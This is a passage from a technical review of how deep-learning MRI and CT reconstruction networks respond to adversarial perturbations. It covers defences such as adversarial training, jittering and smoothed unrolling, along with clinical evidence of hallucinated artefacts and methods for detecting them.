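| Monotone equilibrium model | the denoiser | yes, if the limit holds exactly | yes, if the limit holds exactly | no |
| Vella and Mota's correction | the image to correct | yes | no | no, only an exact data fit |
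| FIRENET | nothing | yes | yes, for nearly sparse images | yes, for nearly sparse images |

### Diffusion models with data-consistency steps

Diffusion models don't fit this table well because their output is random. Hybrid versions use the scanner's data while the model turns noise into an image. Auras and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first follows each denoising step with a projection, which replaces the current image with the nearest one that fits the measurements. This is fast but works only for linear scans. The second takes a gradient step to make the model's current estimate of the clean image fit the measurements better. It also works for nonlinear scans, but takes longer because each step requires backpropagation through the whole model.

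Ideally, the result is a random draw from the images that are plausible given the data, with likelier images drawn more often. Auras and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, under mild assumptions, the problem is well-posed in this setting, so the probabilities change continuously with the measurements. A single drawn image can still change abruptly. In the earlier example, where (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common and the reading has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, an ideal sampler would draw the image with the bright right-hand pixel 38 percent of the time for a reading of 1 and 62 percent of the time for a reading of 1.01.

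An attack of 0.01 therefore changes the odds only moderately. Every image the sampler draws is sharp and fits the anatomy it has learned, but for a patient with (1, 0), more than a third of the images are wrong even if the reading is exact. If the attacker knows which random numbers the software will use, a change of 0.01 may be enough to switch the pixel on. Averaging many draws removes the randomness but produces a half-bright pixel that matches neither patient.

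A trained diffusion model only approximates the ideal sampler, so continuity of the ideal probabilities doesn't guarantee that the model's output is stable. The projection adds another weakness, because it forces the image to fit attacked data as closely as clean data. This can magnify the perturbation in multi-coil MRI at high acceleration, as Zhang and colleagues found for the data-consistency step of an unrolled network.

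## Training against attacks and repairing attacked data

The hybrid methods described so far restrict what a network can do or surround it with a classical algorithm. Engineers can also keep most of the network's design and train the network on disturbed data. A more recent idea is to leave the weights unchanged as well and try to undo the attack in the measurements before reconstructing the image.

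### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its error under attack instead of its error on ordinary scans:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|f_\theta(Ax+\delta)-x\|_2^2\right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network $f_\theta$, and the outer minimisation changes the weights so that this attack does less damage. Training alternates between the two because every change to the weights can create new weak points. Calivá and colleagues used similar training against small blobs.

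The drawback is slower training. Each step of the attack takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly ten times as long. The finished network runs at its normal speed. It is also easy to test fairly, because the whole defence is in the weights and an ordinary gradient attack on the retrained network is therefore an adaptive attack.

Raj and colleagues train a second network to generate perturbations from the measurements, which avoids running a new attack for every training image. The second network learns to increase the reconstruction error while the main network learns to reduce it, and only the main network is needed after training. The main network's loss is its error on clean data plus a multiple of its error on perturbed data. Training starts with only the clean-data error, because attacking a network with random weights would make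 it diverge.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, with 100 measurements of 784 pixels, and on photographs of faces, with 1,000 measurements of 12,288 values. They then attacked each finished network by gradient ascent, without the helper. The adversarially trained networks had lower errors under attack than networks trained normally or with either a penalty on large weights or a limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant.

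The effect of adversarial training on clean images depended on the measurement matrix. With a condition number of about 2, it lowered the clean error too, probably because it reduced overfitting. With a condition number of 8 or 9, clean errors were about the same for all methods, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the size of the attack. Real scans can be much worse conditioned than either matrix, so these tests are only indirect evidence about MRI or CT.

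### A filter on the singular values

Raj and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to the simplest possible network, a single matrix. They assume uncorrelated pixels with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and one perturbation shared by all images. The best matrix then inverts the scan separately along each of its principal directions, but limits the factor it applies to the most weakly measured ones. If $S_1 \le S_2 \le \dots$ are the singular values of $A$, the $m$ weakest directions share the factor

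$$q = \frac{S_1+\dots+S_m}{S_1^2+\dots+S_m^2+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\epsilon^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the attacked data in the loss. Every other direction keeps its exact inverse, $1/S_i$. The number $m$ has to be such that $q$ is the largest factor in the matrix.

For example, suppose a scanner records one pixel at full strength and another at a tenth of full strength, so the singular values are 1 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$ and an attack of up to 0.2, the factor for the weak pixel is $0.1/(0.01+0.02)$, or about 3.3, compared with 10 for the exact inverse. The results below assume that the weak pixel's true value is 1.

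| | Exact inverse | Adversarially trained matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the strong pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Factor for the weak pixel | 10 | 3.3 |
| Weak pixel from clean data | 1 | 0.33 |
| Largest error in the weak pixel under attack | 2 | 1.33 |

The trained matrix is less sensitive because it dims the weak pixel by two thirds, even when there is no attack. For that pixel it acts like Tikhonov regularisation, with a strength that depends on the size of the attack. Tikhonov regularisation would also dim the strong pixel by 2 percent, whereas the trained matrix does not change it.

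If the weak singular value is 0.01 instead, the same calculation gives a factor of 0.5. This is smaller than the strong pixel's factor of 1, so the formula with $m = 1$ no longer applies, and both pixels have a factor of 0.99. Raj and colleagues nevertheless use that formula for singular values approaching zero. Their conclusion still holds, because the exact inverse would magnify errors in the weak pixel 100 times, but the matrix now keeps only about 1 percent of that pixel's brightness.

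The theorem covers a perturbation shared by all images, which is a weaker attack than a patient's scan might face. Raj and colleagues point out that this perturbation need not be the worst one for any of the images, and that training against it won't make a network highly robust. They therefore use the helper network for deep learning. In a simulation of the linear case, with 10 measurements of 20 unknowns, the trained matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4 percent.

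### Adding rotations and missing patches

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of disturbance used in training. In *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that the unrolled network MoDL also failed when they rotated its zero-filled input image by 180 degrees, blanked out a patch (cutout), or replaced a patch with part of another image (cutmix).

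Their generalised adversarial training adds such examples to the training set, with the target image transformed in the same way. The loss has one term for accuracy on the original and transformed examples and another for stability under attack. The stability term compares the network's output under attack with its output without the attack, rather than with the true image. A wrong but stable image would therefore satisfy the stability term, so the accuracy term has to prevent that result.

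They trained and tested on 15-coil knee scans from the fastMRI dataset. Each table cell gives the normalised mean squared error (lower is better), followed by SSIM.

| Training | Clean input | Attacked input | Transformed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0013, 0.944 | 0.4952, 0.439 | 0.6824, 0.758 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027, 0.896 | 0.0052, 0.822 | 0.1294, 0.793 |
| Generalised adversarial | 0.0030, 0.892 | 0.0060, 0.814 | 0.0205, 0.837 |

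Both kinds of adversarial training reduced the error under attack by more than 98 percent, but at least doubled the error on clean scans. Adding the transformations made the network slightly worse on clean and attacked inputs but much better on transformed ones. The test attack ran for 20 steps, versus 10 in training. Like Zhang and colleagues' attacks, it changed the zero-filled image rather than the k-space data, which can exaggerate the instability of a multi-coil network.

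The transformed inputs are a less convincing test. Jia and colleagues rotated the image after simulating the scan, whereas Morshuis and colleagues rotated the knee first, as if the patient had lain at an angle. The receiver coils don't turn with a real patient, so the two procedures give different inputs. Unless the coil sensitivities in MoDL's physics step were rotated too, part of the large error would come from using the wrong forward model. A square hole in the zero-filled image doesn't correspond to a patient's movement either.

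### When random noise is enough

Adding random noise to the training measurements, called jittering, takes much less computation than searching for attacks, but earlier studies had mixed results. It made Genzel and colleagues' networks more robust, while an attack could still make Huang and colleagues' network erase a lesion. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) worked out when jittering gives the best possible protection.

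Their proof is for denoising, where $A$ is the identity and every pixel has its own noisy measurement. It assumes all true images are combinations of a fixed set of patterns, and it covers only symmetric linear methods. Among these, the method with the lowest expected worst-case error removes everything the patterns can't produce and then multiplies the image by a number $\alpha$ below 1. Training with random noise leads to a method of the same form. More noise makes $\alpha$ smaller, so for any attack weaker than the image itself, some noise level gives the optimal $\alpha$.

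Suppose the image has a squared norm of 1, the part of the measurement noise that resembles an image has a squared norm of 0.04, and the attack has a squared norm of at most 0.09. The best multiplier is 0.96 without an attack, but 0.90 minimises the worst-case error. Training with extra noise of 0.068 produces this lower value. The worst-case squared error then falls from 0.235 to 0.226, while the squared error without an attack rises from 0.038 to 0.042. The gain is small because denoising without undersampling is already fairly stable.

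For other scans, jittering is generally not optimal. If the pixels have unit variance, a linear method trained with noise multiplies a direction with singular value $s$ by

$$\frac{s}{s^2+\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the total noise variance. This is Tikhonov regularisation again. In the scan with singular values of 1 and 0.1, $\nu = 0.02$ gives factors of 0.98 and 3.3. An engineer can change $\nu$, but not the two factors independently, and the best protection usually needs a different balance between them. Jittering is still optimal if all the singular values are equal. Krainovic and colleagues' formula for the best method in other cases is a conjecture, which their simulations support. In those simulations, jittering was usually only slightly worse than the optimum.

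They also tested a U-Net on single-coil fastMRI knees at fourfold acceleration, using a gradient attack to alter the k-space data fed to each trained network. Jittering made the network more robust, but adversarial training worked better. They chose the jittering noise level for each attack size by testing candidates on separate validation scans. A hospital would have to choose one level without knowing what attack to expect. The choice of noise level may also explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, since a network trained with too little noise can still fail under a stronger attack.

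Training a network to denoise colour photographs took 3.0 hours of GPU time with jittering, the same as ordinary training, and 9.7 hours with adversarial training using a three-step attack. Jittering also tended to give smoother images than adversarial training at larger attack sizes. In a medical scan, such smoothing could remove a faint lesion, as Colbrook and colleagues' noise-trained U-Net washed out a small detail.

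### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the network reconstructs a scan, too. It makes several noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each and averages the results:

$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[f(y+\eta)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value.

For example, suppose a network sets a hidden pixel to 0 for readings below 1.005 and to 1 for readings above it. Changing the reading from 1.004 to 1.006 then switches the pixel on. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.01$ replaces the jump with a gradual rise, so the same change brightens the pixel by only 0.08. But a clean reading of 1 now gives 0.31 instead of 0, so every patient with that reading gets a faint false pixel.

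Krainovic and colleagues point out that smoothing does not help a linear method, because the added noise averages out. Smoothing therefore would not make the exact inverse of the two-beam scan more stable.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, found that smoothing the whole of MoDL helped little. Their method, smoothed unrolling (SMUG), instead smooths the trained denoiser $D$ in every round:

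$$x_{k+1} = \arg\min_x\; \|Ax-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x-\mathbb{E}_\eta[D(x_k+\eta)]\|_2^2.$$

The team averaged ten noisy copies per round with $\sigma = 0.01$. It also changed how the denoiser was trained, first teaching it to remove noise from good images and then training it inside the loop, with a penalty if its output for a noisy intermediate image differed from its output for the true image. So the benefits come from both the averaging and the new training.

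In *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), Liang, Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to more networks and added a weighted version, in which a small extra network sets the weight of each denoised copy. The table gives average PSNR in decibels for 64 test images per network. The MoDL results come from Li and colleagues and the E2E-VarNet results from Liang and colleagues.

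| Network | Smoothing | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | none | 29.7 | 28.7 | 22.9 |
| MoDL | whole network | 29.8 | 29.1 | 23.7 |
| MoDL | SMUG | 29.4 | 29.2 | 26.8 |
| E2E-VarNet | none | 32.8 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| E2E-VarNet | whole network | 32.6 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| E2E-VarNet | SMUG | 32.6 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| E2E-VarNet | weighted SMUG | 32.8 | 31.4 | 28.3 |

SMUG raised scores under attack by about 4 decibels and lowered scores on clean scans by at most 0.3 decibels. In the MoDL experiment, however, it raised SSIM under attack only from 0.729 to 0.737, while smoothing the whole network raised it to 0.763. With E2E-VarNet, SMUG did better on both measures.

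Liang and colleagues also compared SMUG with adversarial training. On brain scans the two were about equally robust, but adversarial training lost more quality on clean data and took much longer to train. It was also less robust to random noise. Unlike ordinary MoDL, SMUG kept its quality when run for up to 16 rounds instead of the 8 used in training.

SMUG took about 25 seconds per reconstruction. In each round, it runs the denoiser ten times but solves the data-fitting problem only once, whereas smoothing the whole network repeats both steps for every noisy copy of the input. Score-MRI, a diffusion model in the same comparison, took nearly five minutes per scan and was only slightly less robust than SMUG on attacked brain scans.

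Liang and colleagues prove a stability bound for SMUG, but it says almost nothing at the noise level they used. If the denoiser's output never has a norm above $R$, smoothing limits its Lipschitz constant to

$$\frac{2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

For a scan with a null space, the bound on the whole reconstruction stops growing from round to round only if this number is below 1, so $\sigma$ must exceed about $0.8R$. Since $\sigma$ is the noise in a single pixel and $R$ is the norm of a whole image, the total noise in a 320 by 320 image would have to be about 255 times as large as the largest image the denoiser can produce. A denoiser could recover hardly anything from such an input. The theorem also assumes an exact average, while SMUG averages ten copies. The evidence for SMUG's robustness therefore comes from the experiments.

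In those experiments, Liang and colleagues rightly attacked each defended method separately, but their main tests used only ten gradient steps. SMUG's added noise makes each gradient partly random, so a strong attacker would average many gradients before each step and take more steps. SMUG might score lower under that attack.

### Repairing the measurements

Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, leave the trained network unchanged and correct its input. Their method relies on what they call cyclic measurement consistency. Software calculates the data a scanner would measure from a reconstructed image, then reconstructs a second image from those simulated data with the same network. If the original data were clean, the two images should agree. An attack depends on a finely tuned pattern in the original data, so the simulated data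 may not reproduce its effect.

The method searches a small region around the received data for the input that best passes this test, then reconstructs the image from that input. Saberi and colleagues report that this substantially reduces the impact of attacks.

The simulated scan can't always use the same sampling pattern as the real one. Deep MRI copies the measured frequencies into its image, so simulating the same scan would return the original data, and the network would produce the same damaged image of the heart. Simulating a scan that measures different frequencies could reveal the inconsistency.

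Even a different pattern may not expose a false detail that looks like real anatomy. In the earlier scan with the single reading $a + 0.01b$, changing the reading from 1 to 1.01 makes an accurate network return (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The bright right-hand pixel is now part of the image, so any simulated scan of that image will be consistent with it. The original reading of 1 passes the test equally well, so the test gives no basis for choosing 1 over 1.01. The method should therefore work best against damage that the network can't reproduce from a new scan.

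Hospitals could apply the repair to an existing network, but it requires extra computation for every scan instead of during training. Each step of the search has to run the network at least twice and calculate a gradient through both runs.

*Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* reports that its method held up under adaptive attacks and across different data sets, unrolled networks and attack strengths. The method can also work in a "blind" setup and be combined with defences that require training. Adaptive attacks on it are hard to carry out well because the attacker has to account for how the repair will change the perturbed data. As with ACID, the attacks may therefore have been too weak to find the worst case.

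## Risks in the clinic and ways to detect false details

Researchers ran all the attacks described so far on their own computers, where they had the raw data, the trained network and the forward model. An attacker in a hospital would need the same things, plus a way to change a patient's data between the scan and the reconstruction.

### What an attacker would need

Most of the attacks use the network's gradients, and computing those requires its weights, which manufacturers ship inside the product but rarely publish. An attacker could train a substitute network and compute the perturbation on that, but the evidence on whether perturbations transfer between reconstruction methods is mixed. Blobs chosen to defeat Cheng and colleagues' U-Net usually defeated I-RIM too, but perturbations made for Darestani and colleagues' U-Net had little effect on compressed sensing.

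The attacker also needs the forward model, which in MRI includes the sampling pattern and the sensitivity of each coil. To tailor an attack to one patient, the attacker has to wait for that patient's data and finish the search before the scanner computes the image. But an attacker can prepare Gandikota and colleagues' shared CT perturbation in advance.

The raw data usually travel from the detectors to the reconstruction computer inside one manufacturer's system. An attacker may be able to reach a clean-up network more easily if it runs on a separate computer and receives its images over the hospital's network. The finished images then go to an archive.

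Anyone who can change data at one of these points has simpler options than a tiny perturbation. They could replace the raw data with data simulated for a patient with a tumour. Every accurate reconstruction method, including compressed sensing and ACID, would then show the tumour. They could also edit the finished image in the archive. A tiny perturbation is harder to notice in a comparison with the original data, but a hospital normally has no second copy.

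Deliberate attacks seem a minor concern as long as scanners remain closed systems. Even so, Heckel and colleagues list instabilities among the significant hurdles for deep learning in MRI. Researchers usually study attacks because a worst case can expose a weakness that noise or movement might also trigger, as Morshuis and colleagues' results with rotated knee scans suggest.

If tampering became a problem, ordinary computer security would detect it more reliably than a more robust network. A scanner could attach a digital signature to the raw data as soon as it records them, and changing even one bit afterwards would make the signature invalid. This wouldn't help with noise or movement, which are already in the data when the scanner signs them.

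Zhang, Li and Chen (2021), in *Deep learning in image reconstruction*, added barely noticeable noise to the input images of well-known CT reconstruction networks, and false structures appeared in the output. Such an attack often affects only one stage of the imaging chain, so they suggest defending against it by feeding uncontaminated data from elsewhere in the chain into the reconstruction.

Suppose an attacker alters the filtered back-projection after the scanner has computed it. The sinogram is still clean, so the software can compare the network's output with it and correct the differences. The software could also recompute the back-projection and check that the result matches the network's input exactly, because a fixed formula gives the same image every time. Both checks fail if the attacker altered the sinogram itself, since every later stage uses the altered data. Even with a clean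 sinogram, comparing it with the output can't correct a false detail that lies in the null space, but replacing the altered input with the recomputed back-projection can.

### New artefacts in a commercial product

Errors that occur without an attack are a more immediate concern. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions may appear or vanish at very high acceleration, and urge radiologists and health systems to evaluate these tools critically for themselves.

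The most striking figures concern Deep Resolve Boost, which Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve* page describes as reconstruction from raw data to image. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated brain scans that used it with standard scans, in *Deep resolve boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology* (2026). *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* quotes their results:

| Finding for accelerated scans with Deep Resolve Boost | Share |
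|---|---|
| Image quality good or fair | 94.5% |
| Quality better than or equal to the standard scan | 95.7% |
| Artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% |
| New artefacts | 84.8% |

If the percentages for good or fair quality and for new artefacts refer to the same sequences, at least 79 percent of the sequences had a new artefact but were still rated good or fair. The new artefacts often affected the brainstem and deep grey matter. The accelerated scans also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

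In two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better overall and had less noise, but new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there. A radiologist with only the accelerated sequence could not have made this comparison.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* cites this study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The 84.8 percent figure doesn't establish that, because an artefact can be an obvious streak that misleads nobody. The comparison also changed both the amount of data and the reconstruction method, so some of the artefacts may come from the faster scan rather than the reconstruction method. The quoted figures don't include a rate of wrong diagnoses, but they do show that a good overall rating doesn't rule out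 new local errors.

The comparison of 26 patients in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* was more favourable, but it need not conflict with the study by Hakim and colleagues, who also found that overall quality mostly held up. A group of 26 is also too small to rule out uncommon errors. Even if none of the 26 had a misleading false detail, the true rate could be as high as 11 percent.

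### How researchers and regulators judge safety

Published evaluations are poorly suited to finding such errors. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies published between 1995 and 2026. Only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and an assessment by readers on the same data, so nobody can check whether the scores in the other 245 matched what a radiologist would have noticed. They calculated that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres would change a brain scan's PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels.

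Reader studies also have problems. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, agreement among the radiologists, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.457 in one comparison and 0.386 in another, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The share of studies with any reader assessment fell from 32 to 18 percent as the field grew, then recovered to 21 percent. The share was 11.3 percent for studies of generative methods, which Mai and colleagues found were often associated with hallucination. None of the datasets named in the studies covered acute stroke or bleeding, where a missed lesion can be most urgent.

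These percentages are minimums, because Mai and colleagues categorised studies using only titles, abstracts and index terms, and a study may have used readers without mentioning them there. They also stress that they counted what researchers measured and did not estimate how often a product erases a lesion.

They favour judging images by a specific diagnostic task, such as detecting a lesion of a given size. A model observer, a program that looks for a known signal against a background with known statistics, can do this without a radiologist. Its score falls when a reconstruction weakens the signal. None of the 263 studies used a model observer. But developers have to specify the lesion and the background in advance, and with learned reconstruction they may not know which details are at risk.

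In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. They call it impactful if it harms the device's performance and benign if it has no significant effect. A benign hallucination can become impactful later if a doctor returns to the image to answer a different question.

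One CT example compares two poor images. The first has line artefacts because the scanner covered too few angles, and a radiologist can recognise these at once. The second comes from a network that sharpened an image with a quarter of the normal resolution. It shows two loops of bowel and plaque-like features that don't exist, and these errors became evident only in comparison with an image made from complete data.

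Because radiologists miss plausible errors, a network could do more harm than an older method while making fewer errors. Suppose an older method makes ten serious errors and radiologists catch nine, while a network makes four and they catch one. The network then leaves three errors undetected, compared with one for the older method. Granstedt and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a mock diagram, not measured rates. They also leave open how plausible an error must be to count as a hallucination, since that depends on the radiologist's experience and the task.

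Their paper proposes a definition to help with evaluation and doesn't set legal requirements. It recommends testing on images whose diagnoses come from patient follow-up, and on several clinical tasks. The FDA has already cleared Deep Resolve for sale. Clearance generally means the maker has shown that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which is a much weaker standard than a proof of stability. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate. As adopted, it counts many medical devices as high-risk, but in December 2026 those duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

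### Splitting the error into two maps

Developers usually look for false details by subtracting the true image from the reconstruction. This error map mixes errors from noise or a wrong forward model with details the network supplied from its training. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) separates the error into a part the scan can measure reliably and a part it can't.

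They start from the singular values of $A$. Directions with a singular value above a chosen cutoff form the measured part. The rest form the generalised null space, which includes directions that the scan records too weakly to be useful. With a cutoff of 0.1, this space would contain the difference between the two pixels of the two-beam scan, although that scan has no true null space.

For a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a true image $x^*$, the two hallucination maps are

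$$h_{\mathrm{meas}} = \hat{x}_{\mathrm{meas}} - A_\tau^{+}y, \qquad h_{\mathrm{null}} = \mathbf{1}(\hat{x}_{\mathrm{null}}) \odot (\hat{x}_{\mathrm{null}} - x^*_{\mathrm{null}}).$$

$A_\tau^{+}$ is a pseudo-inverse that uses only the directions above the cutoff $\tau$, so $A_\tau^{+}y$ is the part of the image that the data determine reliably. The factor $\mathbf{1}(\hat{x}_{\mathrm{null}})$ is 1 in pixels where the reconstruction has null-space content and 0 elsewhere.

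Suppose a scanner measures only the left of two pixels. The true image is (1, 0.5), and a network returns (0.9, 0.8). The error splits into a measured map, (−0.1, 0), and a null-space map, (0, 0.3). A hospital can compute the −0.1 from the scanner's reading, but computing the 0.3 requires the hidden pixel's true value, 0.5.

Hospitals can therefore produce only the less useful map. It relies on the recorded data being correct, so it would be blank for Deep MRI's ruined heart images, which fitted the altered data perfectly. Developers who have complete reference scans can compute both maps, so the method is suitable for testing a network before it is used on patients.

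The definition also excludes some lost details, although a radiologist would want to know about a missing lesion. If the network in the example had returned 0 for the hidden pixel, the factor in front would be 0, so the null-space map would be blank despite an error of 0.5. Bhadra and colleagues chose this definition so that a pseudo-inverse, which adds nothing from training, would have no null-space hallucinations.

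### Networks that report a range

An interval neural network produces the usual image along with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) tested whether those limits are further apart where a reconstruction has gone wrong.

Engineers start with a finished clean-up network and replace the weights in some of its layers with ranges. If an input of 1 meets a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and later layers carry both limits forward. A short further round of training adjusts the ranges by minimising

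$$\|\max(x-u,\,0)\|_2^2 + \|\max(l-x,\,0)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|u-l\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the true image and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits. The first two terms penalise true values outside the range, and the third penalises wide ranges. Take a pixel whose true value is 0.5, with $\beta = 0.0001$, the value in the CT test. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 costs 0.00002, while a narrower range from 0.55 to 0.6 costs about 0.0025 because it misses the true value. Training therefore widens the range where the network tends to be wrong.

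The CT test used scans missing a 30-degree range of angles. The team altered the network's input so that a random 50-by-50-pixel square of the output was badly wrong. In a separate test, it inserted the silhouette of a dove, a shape that did not appear in the network's training data. The team repeated both tests on a network that removes noise from photographs.

Two other methods served as comparisons. One trains a network to output a variance for each pixel, and the other runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results differ. The table gives the average correlation between the change in each method's uncertainty map and the location of the problem, where 1 is a perfect match.

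| Method | Attack, photographs | Attack, CT | New shape or noise, photographs | New shape, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Trained variance | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Random switching | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The interval network did best in three of the four tests. But with a correlation of 0.56, the change in the uncertainty map accounts for only about a third of the variation in the damage. The test also compared uncertainty maps from the clean and altered inputs. A hospital has only one scan, so it would have to tell a suspicious range from one that is wide for harmless reasons, such as a nearby edge.

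The attack targeted only the reconstruction, not the limits. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that adds a false detail while keeping the range narrow. All the CT test images also came from one patient.

A narrow range can be wrong even without an attack, because the network learns its ranges from training scans. If a hidden pixel was about 0.5 in every training patient, the network will give it a narrow range around 0.5, even for a patient whose true value is 0.9. Drawing several images from a diffusion model and measuring how much they vary has a similar weakness, because all the images can share the same mistake.

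### How large a false detail the data allow

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, published in May 2026 by Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, examines how different two plausible images can be when both fit the same scan. The feasible set of a measurement $y$ contains all plausible images that fit $y$, given noise smaller than $\epsilon$. The diameter of the set is the distance between its two most different images.

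Any single image that a reconstruction method returns is at least half a diameter away from one of those two. Gottschling and colleagues' earlier limit covers the worst scan, whereas this one applies to each scan separately. It holds for every method, including total variation and diffusion models, and training with random noise can't avoid this limit.

The paper also shows which details a method could invent. Suppose that the true image is $x$ and the method returns $x + d$, where $d$ is a false detail. If both images fit the data to within the noise limit, then

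$$\|Ad\| \le \|A(x+d)-y\| + \|y-Ax\| \le 2\epsilon.$$

A false detail that changes the measurements by more than twice the noise limit would show up as a poor fit to the data.

In the earlier scan with the single reading $a + 0.01b$, the images (1, 0) and (1, 1) give readings of 1 and 1.01. With a noise limit of 0.006, both fit a reading of 1.005, so no method can tell them apart. With a limit of 0.004, no reading fits both. This holds whether the noise is random or an attacker chose it, as long as it stays within the limit.

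Iagaru and colleagues turn this into two tests. The first searches a library of earlier scans for images that fit a new patient's data, then shows a radiologist the two that differ most. Under suitable sampling assumptions, the distance between them approaches the true diameter from below as the library grows. A small distance is not reassuring, because the library may lack images that fit the data but differ more.

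The search failed for MRI. The team examined the pairs with the most similar data among more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices at eightfold acceleration. A U-Net still reconstructed different details from the two members of a pair, so the team concluded that the differences in the data were too large to be noise. The search worked for satellite pictures cut into tiny patches, which are much easier to match than full brain slices.

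The second test checks one suspected detail at a time. A radiologist might ask whether the network could have missed a cyst at a particular spot. The software copies a cyst from another scan, removes everything from it that would affect the measurements, and blends the rest into the reconstruction. If the result still looks like a real cyst, the patient's measurements can't rule one out. If only a faint smear remains, the measurements would have revealed a real cyst, so the radiologist can trust an image that fits them and shows no cyst there.

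The team found that added and removed blood vessels, a replaced central ventricle and a pineal cyst all still looked realistic after this treatment. The U-Net's reconstructions of the altered images showed none of these changes. The treatment visibly changed a larger mass, so any method that fits the data should show at least part of the mass.

These examples are the best evidence so far that realistic anatomy can lie in the null space of an MRI scan. The U-Net's failure adds little to this evidence, because the software had removed almost everything that any method could have used to detect the change. The team judged for itself whether the anatomy looked realistic and doesn't report asking a radiologist. It also simulated a single coil from already combined images, whereas a clinical scanner with many coils would leave fewer details undetermined.

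To measure the errors, the team swapped the central ventricles between scans and kept 1,686 of 2,000 pairs after excluding poor matches and inconsistent reconstructions. For each pair, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was usually above but close to the theoretical minimum, which is half the distance between the two images. Reaching that minimum would require a reconstruction halfway between the two images, but the U-Net usually produced one that matched neither.

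The pasting test requires a known, linear forward model and someone who already suspects a particular detail. It won't find a missing lesion that nobody thought to look for. It also shows only that a cyst is possible, not how likely the patient is to have one. If the answer matters, the radiologist needs more data, such as a slower scan or another sequence.

A hospital would also need the raw data and the exact sampling pattern to run the test. The closed systems that prevent attackers from getting these can also block radiologists, so the manufacturer would probably have to build the test into the scanner.
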